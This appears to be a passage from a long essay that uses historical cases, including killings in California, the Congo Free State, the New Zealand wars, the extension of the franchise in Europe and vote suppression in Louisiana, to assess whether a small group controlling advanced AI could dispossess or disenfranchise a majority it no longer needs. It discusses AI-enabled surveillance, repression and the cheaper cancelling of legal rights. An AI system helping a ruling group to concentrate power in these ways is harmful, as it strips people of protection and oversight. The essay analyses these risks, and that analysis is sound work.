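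In 1850 California's first legislature barred Indians from voting, serving on juries and testifying in court. The next year the governor announced that a "war of extermination" would continue until the Indians were extinct. The state borrowed money to pay its militias, and Congress later covered much of the cost. Madley estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Indians, while Indians killed fewer than 1,500 other people. An earlier researcher, Sherburne Cook, had estimated about 4,300 violent deaths among Indians.

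By Madley's figures, direct killing accounts for 8 to 13% of the fall in population. Disease, hunger and displacement account for most of the rest, and officials could easily have prevented some of the hunger. At the Round Valley reservation, rations for Indian workers had fallen to between 160 and 390 calories a day by 1860. The reservations kept hundreds of cattle, but officials would not let Indians eat the meat.

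Settlers killed Indians partly because they had stopped needing them, but the demand for Indian labour also led to killing, even though it kept some people alive. At least 20,000 Indians worked in some form of bondage under American rule, and kidnapping became more common after 1850. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* describes raiders who murdered parents and sold their children's labour. In 1861 the official in charge of Indian affairs in northern California blamed the so-called Indian wars on this trade.

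### The Congo Free State, 1885 to 1908

Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, without a parliament. He profited mainly from ivory at first, then from wild rubber, which became very valuable in the 1890s as manufacturers began making bicycle and car tyres. Only the people who lived in the forest could collect it in large amounts, so Leopold needed their labour, and his agents used terror to force them to work.

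Agents set each village a rubber quota. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough, flogged men who brought too little, and burned villages that refused. Some officers demanded a severed hand for every cartridge used, as proof that their soldiers had not wasted ammunition on hunting. Soldiers who had missed or gone hunting sometimes cut hands off living people.

Killing rubber collectors left fewer people to collect rubber later, but agents had little reason to care because they earned commission and expected to go home after a few years. The vines were also running out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model fits this case well. Rubber was valuable, the people who collected it had no better employer, and Leopold's army made it easy to force them to work.

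Nobody counted the population before 1885, and estimates of how far it fell range from one million to fifteen million. A 1924 census found about ten million people. Sleeping sickness and smallpox caused many of the deaths, and both spread more easily among people who were hungry or fleeing soldiers.

Leopold behaved very differently in Belgium, where he had to work with a parliament, than in the Congo. During his reign Belgium barred children under twelve from industrial work and gave every adult man the vote. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) argues that the contrast came from whom Leopold depended on to stay in power, and that racism alone cannot explain it. The comparison is rare in holding the ruler's character constant, but it cannot fully separate power from race, because the people Leopold could abuse without losing power were also the ones Europeans despised.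 The Congo is strong evidence that rulers can exploit people for their labour and kill them in the process, but weak evidence about how rulers treat people whose labour they do not want.

### Māori, who could fight

About 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand in 1840, when many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. Māori had owned muskets for decades and had used them in wars against one another. They also grew much of the settlers' food. Britain therefore had good reason to negotiate, though the English text of the treaty gave Britain more authority than the Māori text did.

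By the late 1850s settlers outnumbered Māori and wanted more land. There had already been fighting in the 1840s, and the wars that followed lasted until 1872. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori in trenches and bunkers drove back some 1,700 British troops. By one common count, the wars killed about 2,150 Māori and 745 soldiers and settlers on the other side, a ratio of about three to one, which is much less lopsided than California's.

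New Zealand's government confiscated more than three million acres of Māori land, although it later returned or paid for some of it. It also set up a court that turned communal land into individual titles, which were easier to buy. Māori owned about 80% of the North Island in 1860 and 27% in 1910, and they lost more land through law and purchase than through war. Their population fell to about 42,000 in 1896, mostly because of disease, but it recovered, and nearly 900,000 New Zealanders now identify as Māori.

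Māori still kept more than many other colonised peoples did. Followers of the Māori king kept the government out of a large part of the North Island until the 1880s. In 1867 Parliament created four Māori seats and let all Māori men vote, twelve years before it gave the vote to all European men. Four seats were far fewer than the Māori population justified. The government made these changes partly to reward its Māori allies and pacify its Māori opponents, which suggests that it valued Māori cooperation.

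On the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, Māori were the stronger side. In 1835 about 900 of them landed there with guns. The islands' 1,700 Moriori met and decided to keep their ancestral law against killing. The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Moriori and Māori descended from the same Polynesian settlers, so European ideas about race cannot explain what happened. The two New Zealand cases suggest that being able to fight back reduces killing but offers less protection against losing land.

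### Mexico, where the conquerors needed allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Steel, horses and guns gave them an advantage, but the Mexica (often called Aztecs) drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, the following year and killed hundreds of them. Cortés returned with tens of thousands of local warriors. Many came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy the Mexica had never conquered, and others from cities whose people hated paying the Mexica tribute. Meanwhile, smallpox had killed much of the capital's population, including the emperor. The city fell in August 1521 after a siege in which Spaniards were a small minority of the attackers.

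The Spaniards wanted gold, tribute and workers more than empty land. The crown gave individual conquerors the right to collect tribute and labour from whole towns. Estimates of central Mexico's population in 1519 run from about 5 million to 25 million, and only one or two million native people remained by the early seventeenth century. Epidemics caused most of the deaths, although forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse. The Spaniards did not intend the population to fall, and they complained about the shortage of workers.

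The Spaniards' allies did better for a time. Tlaxcala kept its own government and won privileges that other cities lacked. But in 1560 the council of another ally, Huejotzingo, wrote to the king that its people had fed the Spaniards and fought for them, and now faced ruinous tribute. Cortés had needed their help in 1521, but royal officials no longer did. A ruling group with obedient AI might never need such allies, so it would have less reason to offer anyone privileges.

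### Wanting labour and wanting land

The Australian anthropologist Patrick Wolfe thought these differences between colonies followed a pattern. As E-International Relations summarises his theory, some colonisers preserve the societies they conquer to live off their labour and resources. Settlers want the land and intend to stay, so the people living there are in their way. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Wolfe describes settler colonialism as "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Settlers can eliminate a people by killing, moving or absorbing them. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism*, he calls assimilation a way of getting rid of natives by turning them into settlers.

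Wolfe also noted that North American colonists took land from Native Americans while enslaving Africans. The same rulers could want one people gone and work hard to keep another from leaving. If AI ended the need for human labour, the majority would be in a position more like that of Native Americans in his account, but only if the ruling group also wanted the majority's land.

Critics think Wolfe distinguished too sharply between removing native people and exploiting them. Englert (2020), in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession*, argues that settlers have often done both, and that settler colonies have dispossession in common. The historian Robin Kelley makes a similar objection about South Africa, where white settlers took most of the land and also depended on African workers. California doesn't fit Wolfe's distinction well either, since settlers there killed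 and enslaved native people in the same years.

The word "elimination" is also too broad. It covers both a massacre and a school that forbids children to speak their parents' language. These may serve the same end, but we can't use a theory that predicts either one to judge how much danger people are in. Wolfe's distinction is more useful for identifying a ruler's motives than for predicting how far the ruler will go, which depends on other things. A ruler who wants labour has a reason to keep people alive and under control, and one who wants land has a reason to make them leave.

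### How much of this carries over to AI

People remember these cases because they were terrible, so they cannot show how often a large power differential leads to atrocity. That would require a list of all the very unequal relationships in history, including the uneventful ones, and nobody has made one. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) does something similar for a narrower question. It covers 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 (28%) led to genocide or to mass killing of political opponents. Every government in the study was in crisis, so these figures describe rulers under threat better than rulers who have nothing to fear.

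Large gaps in power have often existed without atrocities. Britain occupied Iceland, which had no army, in 1940 to gain bases there, but it promised compensation and largely left the government alone. The United States had almost complete power over Japan after 1945 and spent heavily on feeding its people. Both occupiers had other reasons to behave well, since Britain needed American support and the United States wanted Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union. Even so, these cases show that a stronger side can want land from people who cannot fight back and still treat them decently.

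The gap in power between California's government and its native peoples was at least as wide in 1920 as in 1850, but the massacres had stopped, in part because settlers already had the land and more Americans had come to see native people as having rights. A wide gap in power seems to make atrocities easier to commit without giving the stronger group a motive to commit them.

Ideology was often part of the motive. Harff found that mass killing was about two and a half times as likely when a country's leaders held a belief that excluded some group from the society they wanted to build. Californian legislators could strip Indians of legal protection because most voters did not regard them as members of the same community. Members of an AI-backed ruling group would start out as fellow citizens of at least some of the majority, which should give those people some protection, though the Highland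 evictions suggest that it may not protect their homes. Beliefs can also change to suit interests, as they did among landlords who came to see their tenants as a surplus population.

Some of the worst violence came from large numbers of fairly poor people. California's newcomers needed land, food and wages at once, and politicians competed for their votes. A small, extremely rich ruling group would not have large numbers of poor supporters with such needs. It might still want land, energy or water for its machines, and those needs could grow much faster than a human population. If it could get these resources from deserts, the sea or space, it would have less reason to evict anyone. The population figures from Mexico, California and New Zealand also include many deaths from diseases to which native people had little immunity, so they overstate the effect of unequal power alone.

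These cases therefore support some of the five harms more strongly than others. Dispossession has the most support because it happened in nearly all of them, including one in which rulers and ruled belonged to the same people. Exploitation was worst where rulers wanted labour, so the Congo and Mexico are weak evidence about a fully automated economy. Neglect occurred at Round Valley and, less severely, in the Highland famine, and it required only that those in charge cared more about something else. California is the most relevant case for killing, but it combined a demand for land with racial contempt and a large influx of settlers. It shows that people whose labour has become replaceable can be killed in large numbers, but not that losing their usefulness would be enough to cause it.

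Outside opinion sometimes limited abuse, as when British reformers turned against the slave trade. The shipping clerk E. D. Morel noticed that ships from the Congo arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and returned with mostly guns and ammunition. He and the British consul Roger Casement collected evidence of abuse, missionaries photographed mutilated children, and a commission that Leopold himself had appointed confirmed much of it. In 1908 Belgium took the colony from him. Forced labour continued, but the worst of the terror ended.

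Public opinion could hurt Leopold because he depended on people outside the Congo. He had borrowed from the Belgian state, needed other governments to recognise his claim, and could not have fought Britain. Nobody outside California put similar pressure on its government, and Washington helped to pay for the killing. A ruling group that controlled one country might still have to worry about foreign lenders, suppliers and armies. If it controlled the most capable AI everywhere, those foreigners would also be part of the majority outside the ruling group.

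## Do people win rights because they can revolt?

Europe's poor in the nineteenth century could bring down a government, which Highland tenants and native Californians could not do. Crowds in Paris overthrew one king in 1830 and another in 1848. Over the following decades, the rulers of most western countries gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. One explanation is that these rulers feared losing everything in a revolution. If so, they first granted the vote because people could revolt, and AI that made revolt hopeless would remove that original reason.

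### Why a promise was not enough

An elite that fears revolt could hand out money or cheap bread instead of extending the vote, and so stay in power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why that may not work. The poor can revolt only occasionally, for instance when a slump or a lost war has weakened the government. At other times the elite has no reason to pay, because it has no revolt to fear. The poor know this, so they do not believe a promise to go on sharing. Extending the vote avoids this commitment problem because it lets the poor set taxes even when they cannot revolt.

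In the model, everyone learns at the start of each year whether a revolt is possible. The elite then extends the vote or decides how much to pay the poor, and the poor accept or revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth. The poor share the rest and the elite gets nothing.

Suppose people value next year's income at *b* times this year's, a revolt is possible in a share *q* of years, and the elite pays *p* in those years only. In a year when revolt is possible, the poor value this arrangement at

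*p* × [1 + *bq* / (1 − *b*)].

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10. Revolt gives the poor 20 a year forever, which is worth 200. The elite can pay at most 30 in any year, and the vote gives the poor 25 every year.

| | Revolt possible one year in ten | Revolt possible nine years in ten | One year in ten, after AI |
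|---|---|---|---|
| Value of revolt | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Value of 30 in each threatened year | 57 | 273 | 57 |
| Value of the vote | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Elite's cheapest way to prevent revolt | Extend the vote | Pay about 22 in threatened years | Pay about 5.3 in threatened years |

In the first column, even the largest payments are worth far less to people than a revolt, so only giving them the vote will prevent one. More surprisingly, people in the second column, who can revolt almost every year, may never get the vote, because the elite will have to keep paying them and they can count on the money.

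In the last column, AI has cut the yield of revolt to 1 a year. Revolts in the model always succeed, so a low yield represents a small chance of success. A payment of 5.3 in one year out of ten averages about 0.5 a year, compared with 25 under the vote. AI would not have to make revolt hopeless to have this effect, because payments would be enough to prevent revolt once its yield fell below 5.7 a year, a little over a quarter of what it was before.

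The line between when elites pay the poor and when they extend the vote is less clear than this comparison suggests. Acemoglu and Robinson revised their paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies the revised part as the proposition about when elites choose each option. The poor might accept 30 this year if they expected to get the vote at the next threat. If threats came one year in ten, this deal would be worth about 148 to them, so they would still revolt. If threats came every third year, it would be worth about 218, so they would accept it, but the elite would be tempted to postpone the vote at each new threat. The poor would accept the delay only while they believed they would eventually get the vote.

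The model also leaves out the obvious alternative to paying, which is force. In their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites create democracy when repression is costly enough and nobody believes their promises. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, turn this into a rule. An elite facing revolt prefers extending the vote to repression if

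cost of repression > yearly loss from democracy / (1 − *b*).

If the vote costs the elite the same 25 a year that it gives the poor, the right-hand side is 250. An elite that would lose 300 from repression, through mutinies and ruined trade, would grant the vote, but one that could use machines to repress the poor for 30 would not. AI could both make repression cheaper and give the elite more to lose from voters, as Garfinkel expects.

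### Germany, Britain and the timing of reform

Acemoglu and Robinson use the second column to explain why Germany moved towards democracy later than Britain and France, where workers had weaker organisations, even though it had the largest workers' movement in Europe in the late nineteenth century. German men could vote for a national parliament, but it could not choose the government. In the 1880s the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, gave workers insurance against sickness, accidents and old age instead of full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that German workers could trust these benefits to last because the workers were always a threat.

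The timing of Bismarck's insurance laws fits poorly with the idea that people win rights because they can revolt. Socialists won only about 6% of the vote in 1881, two years before the first law, and Bismarck banned their meetings and newspapers from 1878 to 1890. He seems to have used both money and force to stop a small movement from growing.

Elites have also redistributed land to delay sharing power. South Korea redistributed half its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter in the years around 1950, when both governments feared communism. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the resulting equality helps explain why both countries stayed undemocratic for decades. The farmers gained land, which was more lasting than a yearly payment, but they gained no say in government.

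Britain's record is also mixed. In 1842 more than three million people signed a petition by the Chartists, a movement that demanded the vote for all men. Parliament rejected it and did not widen the vote again until 1867, after a slump and riots in London's Hyde Park. The 1867 act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. But the Hyde Park rioters mostly tore down railings, and they look less dangerous than the Chartists had been at their peak. If so, something besides the elite's fear of revolt must have changed by 1867.

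### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

The election of 1831 allows a more careful test, because it was almost a referendum on reform. At most 3% of England's people could vote, and the big industrial cities other than London and Liverpool had no members of Parliament of their own. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots, named after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on the rioters' threatening letters. They burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The following March a bill to reform Parliament passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election to get a safer majority, which his party, the Whigs, won.

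Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then compared the shares of seats that the Whigs and their Radical allies, who favoured reform, won in 1830 and 1831. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards reform. By the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the national swing.

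Local riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. This is evidence against the possibility that labourers rioted most where opinion was already shifting. The first riots broke out in Sevenoaks and others spread from there along the main roads, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks to estimate the riots' effect. Travel time should affect how many riots a place had, but has no obvious reason to affect its politics otherwise. This method and another that matched similar constituencies gave estimates two to five times as large. The top of that range is hard to believe, since it implies that the riots caused about two and a half times the swing that actually happened.

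Fear of the rioters very probably moved voters, but the outcome differed from the model's. The labourers who rioted gained nothing, and courts hanged 19 of them and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, mostly by adding middle-class householders and better-off tenants, who might help the elite against the rioters.

Historians also disagree about what the reformers wanted. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey as saying he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread him and made errors in presenting the evidence. Aidt and Franck themselves note that Whig leaders had favoured limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.

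*What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, an analysis of the 302–301 vote, found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important. Some members also voted for the bill because their counties stood to gain seats. Violence in towns influenced members somewhat, but violence in the countryside did not. Rural riots may therefore have frightened voters in small market towns more than they frightened Parliament.

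### Revolutions in other countries

Nobody can directly measure how frightened a past government was, so Aidt and Jensen used revolutions abroad as a substitute in their study of European countries between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that an uprising in Paris would alarm the rulers of Prussia and encourage their opponents even if nothing had changed in Prussia. One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform. For a country with a 4% chance of reform in a given year, that would mean a chance of about 6.8%.

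Aidt and Jensen allowed for national income, education, inequality, war and other influences. They calculate that any influences they missed would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as those they measured to explain the whole result. But revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, and statistics on voting reforms cannot easily separate the two. In March 1848, a month after the revolution in Paris, the new king of Denmark gave up absolute rule when about 15,000 people marched to his palace, though his government had already announced plans for a constitution in January.

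Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar evidence from Africa in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. This supports the European results, but the studies share several researchers and use the same approach, so they are not fully independent.

Fear of revolt plays a smaller role in a wider survey, Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), which covers every transition to democracy since 1800. He finds that rulers may have deliberately shared or surrendered power in at most about a third of cases, for reasons that include avoiding revolution and motivating citizens to fight. In more than two-thirds, they were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. Marcos's early election in the Philippines looks like such a mistake.

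Revolt can still matter in those cases, because a ruler's mistake endangers him only if somebody can exploit it. But Treisman's finding suggests another way AI could help a ruling group, which is by giving it better information and advice. If many democracies began with a dictator's misjudgement, a better-informed and better-advised dictator would give his opponents fewer chances.

Women's suffrage is the clearest exception to the theory. Britain's suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think they posed a serious threat of revolution. They think women gained the vote in 1918 and 1928 mostly because ideas about women were changing. Women's votes were also not expected to shift much money from rich to poor, so the rich had relatively little to lose.

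### What elites could gain from a wider vote

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that much of the elite gained from extending the vote. Politicians who need only a few votes can buy them with jobs and favours. Once the electorate is large, they do better by promising things everyone can use, such as clean water.

Suppose a candidate has 100 to spend. He can divide it among individual voters or spend it on a sewer worth 1.5 to each of them. With 100 voters, he can win by giving 51 of them 1.96 each and the rest nothing, so voters get 1 each on average. With 1,000 voters, the same money would give a majority only 0.2 each, and a rival who promised the sewer would beat him. The original 100 voters would then get 1.5 each, so they would gain by letting 900 other people vote.

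Lizzeri and Persico point to the growth of spending on public health in Victorian towns. Cholera, which reached Britain in 1831, gave rich people a reason to care about the drains in poor streets. But many members of the elite expected to lose from reform. Viscount Cranborne, a leading Conservative, called the struggle over it "a battle not of parties, but of classes". Lizzeri and Persico's theory probably explains the support from part of the elite better than it explains why the others gave in.

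This motive does not depend on revolt, so it could persist even if machines made revolt impossible, but only if the elite still used the same services as everyone else. A ruling group with its own water supply, clinics and guards, like the self-sufficient family that Carvalho imagines, would gain little from a politician who promised better sewers.

### What democracy costs the rich

Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, starts from what the rich would lose under democracy. If a government taxes all income at a rate *t* and divides the proceeds equally, a person with income *y* loses

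*t* × (*y* − average income).

Suppose the average income is 4 and a 30% tax is shared out equally. Someone with an income of 6 loses 0.6 overall, while someone with 20 loses 4.8. The rich should therefore accept democracy more readily in a more equal society. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, adds that people mind a given tax less as they grow richer, and that owners worry less about elections if they can move their wealth abroad.

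Inequality gives the poor more to gain from revolt, so in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a very equal society may never become democratic, because too few people are discontented. But Boix argues that inequality also gives the rich more reason to resist democracy. If advanced AI widened the income gap and also took away the means of revolt, the rich could have more reason to resist democracy while the poor could no longer force it on them.

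Boix himself is fairly optimistic about rich democracies. He describes two futures, one in which AI replaces all workers except the highly skilled and one in which it replaces all workers, and he thinks the first is more likely. He expects AI to raise average incomes in advanced economies, and of the 69 democracies that collapsed between 1800 and 2007, none had an income above $10,000 a person. Elections also give politicians a reason to respond to new hardships before those hardships threaten the system. He worries more about poorer countries, which may lose their factories when robots make cheap labour unnecessary.

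High-income democracies have usually survived, but Turkey and Hungary both had incomes above $10,000 per person when they became much less democratic in the 2010s. Rich countries have also needed most of their people as workers until now, so we can't tell from their record whether wealth would protect a democracy that did not need them. Boix considers whether the equality of the twentieth century, rather than high income, kept these democracies stable. In response, he cites research finding that high development cancels the harm inequality does to democratic stability, but that research also covers only economies that depended on human workers.

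He also expects AI to make wealth more mobile. That is true of software but much less true of data centres and power stations, which a government can tax or seize because they are hard to move. In a footnote, though, he raises the possibility that AI could plan an economy as well as markets do. Whoever controlled the state could then control nearly everything, and losing an election would be far worse.

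Boix is gloomier about repression. Dictators usually know little about who really supports them. AI can help them find their opponents and arrest a few people instead of attacking a crowd, which takes fewer resources and provokes less anger. He also thinks some governments may have a "robotized" police force. Protesters can use technology to organise too, but he reports little evidence that it has helped them turn dictatorships into democracies. He suggests that opponents may turn from street protests to cyberattacks on the government's AI systems. A few skilled people could then do as much damage as a crowd once did, unless the ruling group's AI was better at defending than theirs was at attacking.

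### Soldiers who wanted something in return

Governments have needed the poor to fight as well as to keep the peace. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal when a larger share of their people take part in war, a share he called the military participation ratio. Ancient Athens relied on poor citizens to row its warships, and those citizens voted in its assembly. Medieval kings, who relied on a small number of armoured horsemen, gave them land and the peasants on it.

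Modern wars offer similar examples. About 40% of British men had no vote before the First World War. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 and 20 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. Aidt and Jensen also find some evidence that wars triggered voting reforms in Europe.

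The highest American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage attribute such increases during mass wars largely to the argument that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, fairness required it to tax rich men more. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) compares inheritance taxes across countries from 1816 to 2000 and finds strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes, but little evidence that extending the vote did.

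That is awkward for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which requires voters to take more from the rich than the elite would have given. They cite British taxes, which rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, but that period includes the First World War. Schooling is better evidence for their theory, because the share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, before Britain had fought any mass war.

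Military service has not always brought rights. Conscripts who cannot safely refuse to serve have little bargaining power, much like serfs who cannot leave. North Korea has more than a million soldiers, and none of them can vote the government out. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most Black residents from voting until the 1960s.

Technology first created mass armies and then made them less useful. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) traces the size of the great powers' forces from 1600 to 2000. Railways made it possible to move and feed huge armies, but weapons that could hit distant targets precisely later reduced the need for them. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and France and Germany had stopped conscripting by 2011.

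Taxes on the rich have since fallen. The top American income tax rate was 70% in 1973 and is now 37%. In 2003 the United States cut taxes two months after invading Iraq with a volunteer army. The tax cut would have been hard to defend if the country had been drafting soldiers. But top rates also fell in Finland, which kept conscription, so smaller armies cannot be the only cause. Other parts of the bargain survived. Social spending in OECD countries grew from about 15% of national income in 1980 to about 21%, and none of these countries took away the vote because it needed fewer soldiers.

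This is some comfort, since most people kept their rights even though governments needed far fewer soldiers. But those people could still strike, vote, and pay or withhold taxes. They had lost only one kind of leverage, whereas advanced AI might remove several at once.

Governments also still need soldiers. Ukraine has had to mobilise hundreds of thousands of people despite using enormous numbers of drones, and Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have brought back conscription. For now, a government that expects a long war has to demand a lot from ordinary people.

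### Revolts need leaders

Poor, angry people may not revolt unless somebody organises them. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies break down, argues in *End Times* (2023) that the organisers usually come from "counter-elites", educated and ambitious people who cannot get the positions they expected. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers, and Turchin thinks the United States already produces too many lawyers. It had 1.5 for every 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, and new lawyers have split into a well-paid group and a much larger one that starts on about a third as much.

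Earlier machines mostly displaced people without degrees. Turchin expects AI to threaten people with advanced degrees, and Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Many unemployed lawyers and analysts would know how to draft a political programme, raise money and run a campaign. The majority could therefore pose a greater threat to the ruling group for perhaps a decade, before AI surveillance and automated forces became good enough to reduce that threat.

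The evidence for such a surge is thin so far. More than nine in ten American law graduates of 2024 found work within ten months. The Stanford figures show that employment has fallen among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but that is far from a revolutionary movement. Turchin also accepts that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages peaked in the late 2010s and is now declining, though he considers the size of this age group a secondary cause of unrest.

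Organised workers have already won some protection from automation. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. The next year, American dockworkers failed to get a complete ban on automated equipment but secured protection against fully automated machines. Both groups won by withholding work their employers still needed, so their success is weak evidence of what unemployed people could achieve.

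Unrest can also end badly for the people who take part in it. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in the year Hitler took power. Leaders of a revolt may, like Lenin, want to replace the ruling group more than they want to share power. A ruling group could buy the leaders off, since finding good posts for 100,000 discontented graduates costs much less than satisfying 100 million people.

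If AI did make revolt more likely for a few years, Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that people should use those years to demand a share in later decisions rather than payments.

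## Can protections outlast the leverage that won them?

People who won a share in later decisions could still lose it. The majority can bargain now, but any deal has to hold after the majority can no longer punish those who break it. This commitment problem is harder than the one Europe's poor faced in the nineteenth century, because they could expect another slump or lost war to make revolt possible again. People whom machines had replaced as both workers and soldiers could not expect that, so their protections would depend entirely on someone else's willingness and ability to enforce them.

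### Power in law and power in fact

Acemoglu and Robinson first treated the vote as a way to make promises last, but in a later model they were less confident that it would. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes power that people hold by law, such as a vote, from power they hold in fact, which comes from money, weapons or the ability to organise. An elite that loses legal power has a reason to buy more of the other kind, through lobbying, bribery or hired thugs. The result may be what they call a captured democracy, where elections continue but the economic rules still favour the elite.

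A simplified version shows how completely spending can cancel a legal right. Suppose the elite spends *x*, and each unit of spending buys *k* units of actual power. The vote gives citizens *v* units of power, and their ability to organise adds an amount that varies unpredictably from year to year. The elite gets its way when

*kx* − *v* > citizens' power to organise.

The elite spends until one more unit would cost as much as it is likely to bring in, and that point depends only on the difference *kx* − *v*. If citizens gain the vote, the elite therefore spends *v* / *k* more to restore the old difference, and its chance of getting its way is the same as before. If the extra cost is greater than what control is worth, the elite gives up, and the legal right has worked.

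AI would matter here by raising *k*, the amount of power each unit of spending buys. If the vote is worth 6 units of power and *k* is 1, the elite has to spend 6 more units to cancel it. If AI raises *k* to 10, through better lobbying, surveillance or automated guards, cancelling the vote costs only 0.6 units.

### Louisiana after the soldiers left

The American South after the Civil War provides a test of this distinction. In 1867 Congress gave Black men in most of the defeated states the vote and relied on the army to protect it. More than a thousand Black candidates won seats in state legislatures and constitutional conventions over the next decade. Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* describes research by Mario Chacón, Jeffrey Jensen and Sidak Yntiso that compared those victories with the locations of army posts and found that counties with soldiers nearby elected more Black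 legislators.

The army might have chosen places where Black candidates would have won anyway. The study partly addresses this by looking at what happened as posts closed, since most closed because Congress was shrinking the whole force. The number of posts fell from roughly 200 in 1871 to 70 in 1876, and the last soldiers protecting Republican state governments withdrew in 1877.

The Fifteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying the vote because of race, stayed in the Constitution. But white Democrats in Louisiana got around it with violence, bribery and stuffed ballot boxes, and later with new registration laws (64 Parishes, *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*).

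| Registered voters in Louisiana | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

By 1922 only 598 Black voters remained in Louisiana. The new voting rules never mentioned race. They included a poll tax, a literacy test that the local registrar graded as he pleased, and an exemption for men whose fathers or grandfathers had been registered in 1867, before Black Louisianans could vote. Black citizens sued repeatedly and lost. The Supreme Court struck down the grandfather exemption in 1915, but it had been available for only a few months, many years earlier.

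Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, measured the effect of a similar device, the Understanding Clause, which let registrars turn away anyone who failed to explain a passage of the constitution to their satisfaction. The rule was neutral on paper, but registrars applied it with bias, so in parishes (Louisiana's counties) that used it, Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points while white registration hardly changed.

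Twenty years passed between the soldiers' departure and the collapse in voter registration. Judging by the rolls of 1897, the right to vote looked secure, but fraud had already made it worth much less. A majority that had lost its leverage to AI might also keep its rights on paper for years and take this as proof that they were safe.

Black voters in the South lost their rights because the soldiers protecting them belonged to a distant government whose voters had stopped caring. Unlike in the AI argument, their labour was still valuable, since cotton planters needed Black workers as much in 1900 as in 1870. The South is therefore good evidence about protections that depend on an outside enforcer, but little evidence about automation itself.

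The Fifteenth Amendment still mattered later, because it gave Congress the authority to pass the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, registration among eligible Black residents rose from about 7% to about 60% in under three years. A right that nobody enforces can still be useful if someone is later able and willing to enforce it. Black southerners had organised for decades to bring the federal government back. If a ruling group controlled the only effective force, the people outside it would have no such government to call on.

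### Children who kept their place in school

In 1982 the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that let public schools refuse children who were in the country illegally. These children cannot vote, the government can deport their families, and most are too young to work. Yet the ruling, *Plyler v. Doe*, has survived many attempts to get around it. California voters approved a ban on schooling for such children in 1994, and Alabama ordered schools to check pupils' immigration status in 2011. Courts or settlements blocked both, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Tennessee tries to follow Alabama's lead on denying education to migrants* (2025).

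*Undocumented Students Still Have a Right to Education* (Najarro, 2025) counts challenges to that right in at least seven states in 2025, none of which had succeeded by early January 2026. Illinois and Massachusetts instead wrote the right into their own laws. *Texas bill would charge undocumented students tuition for public schools* (Ardary, 2026) reports a new challenge from December 2026.

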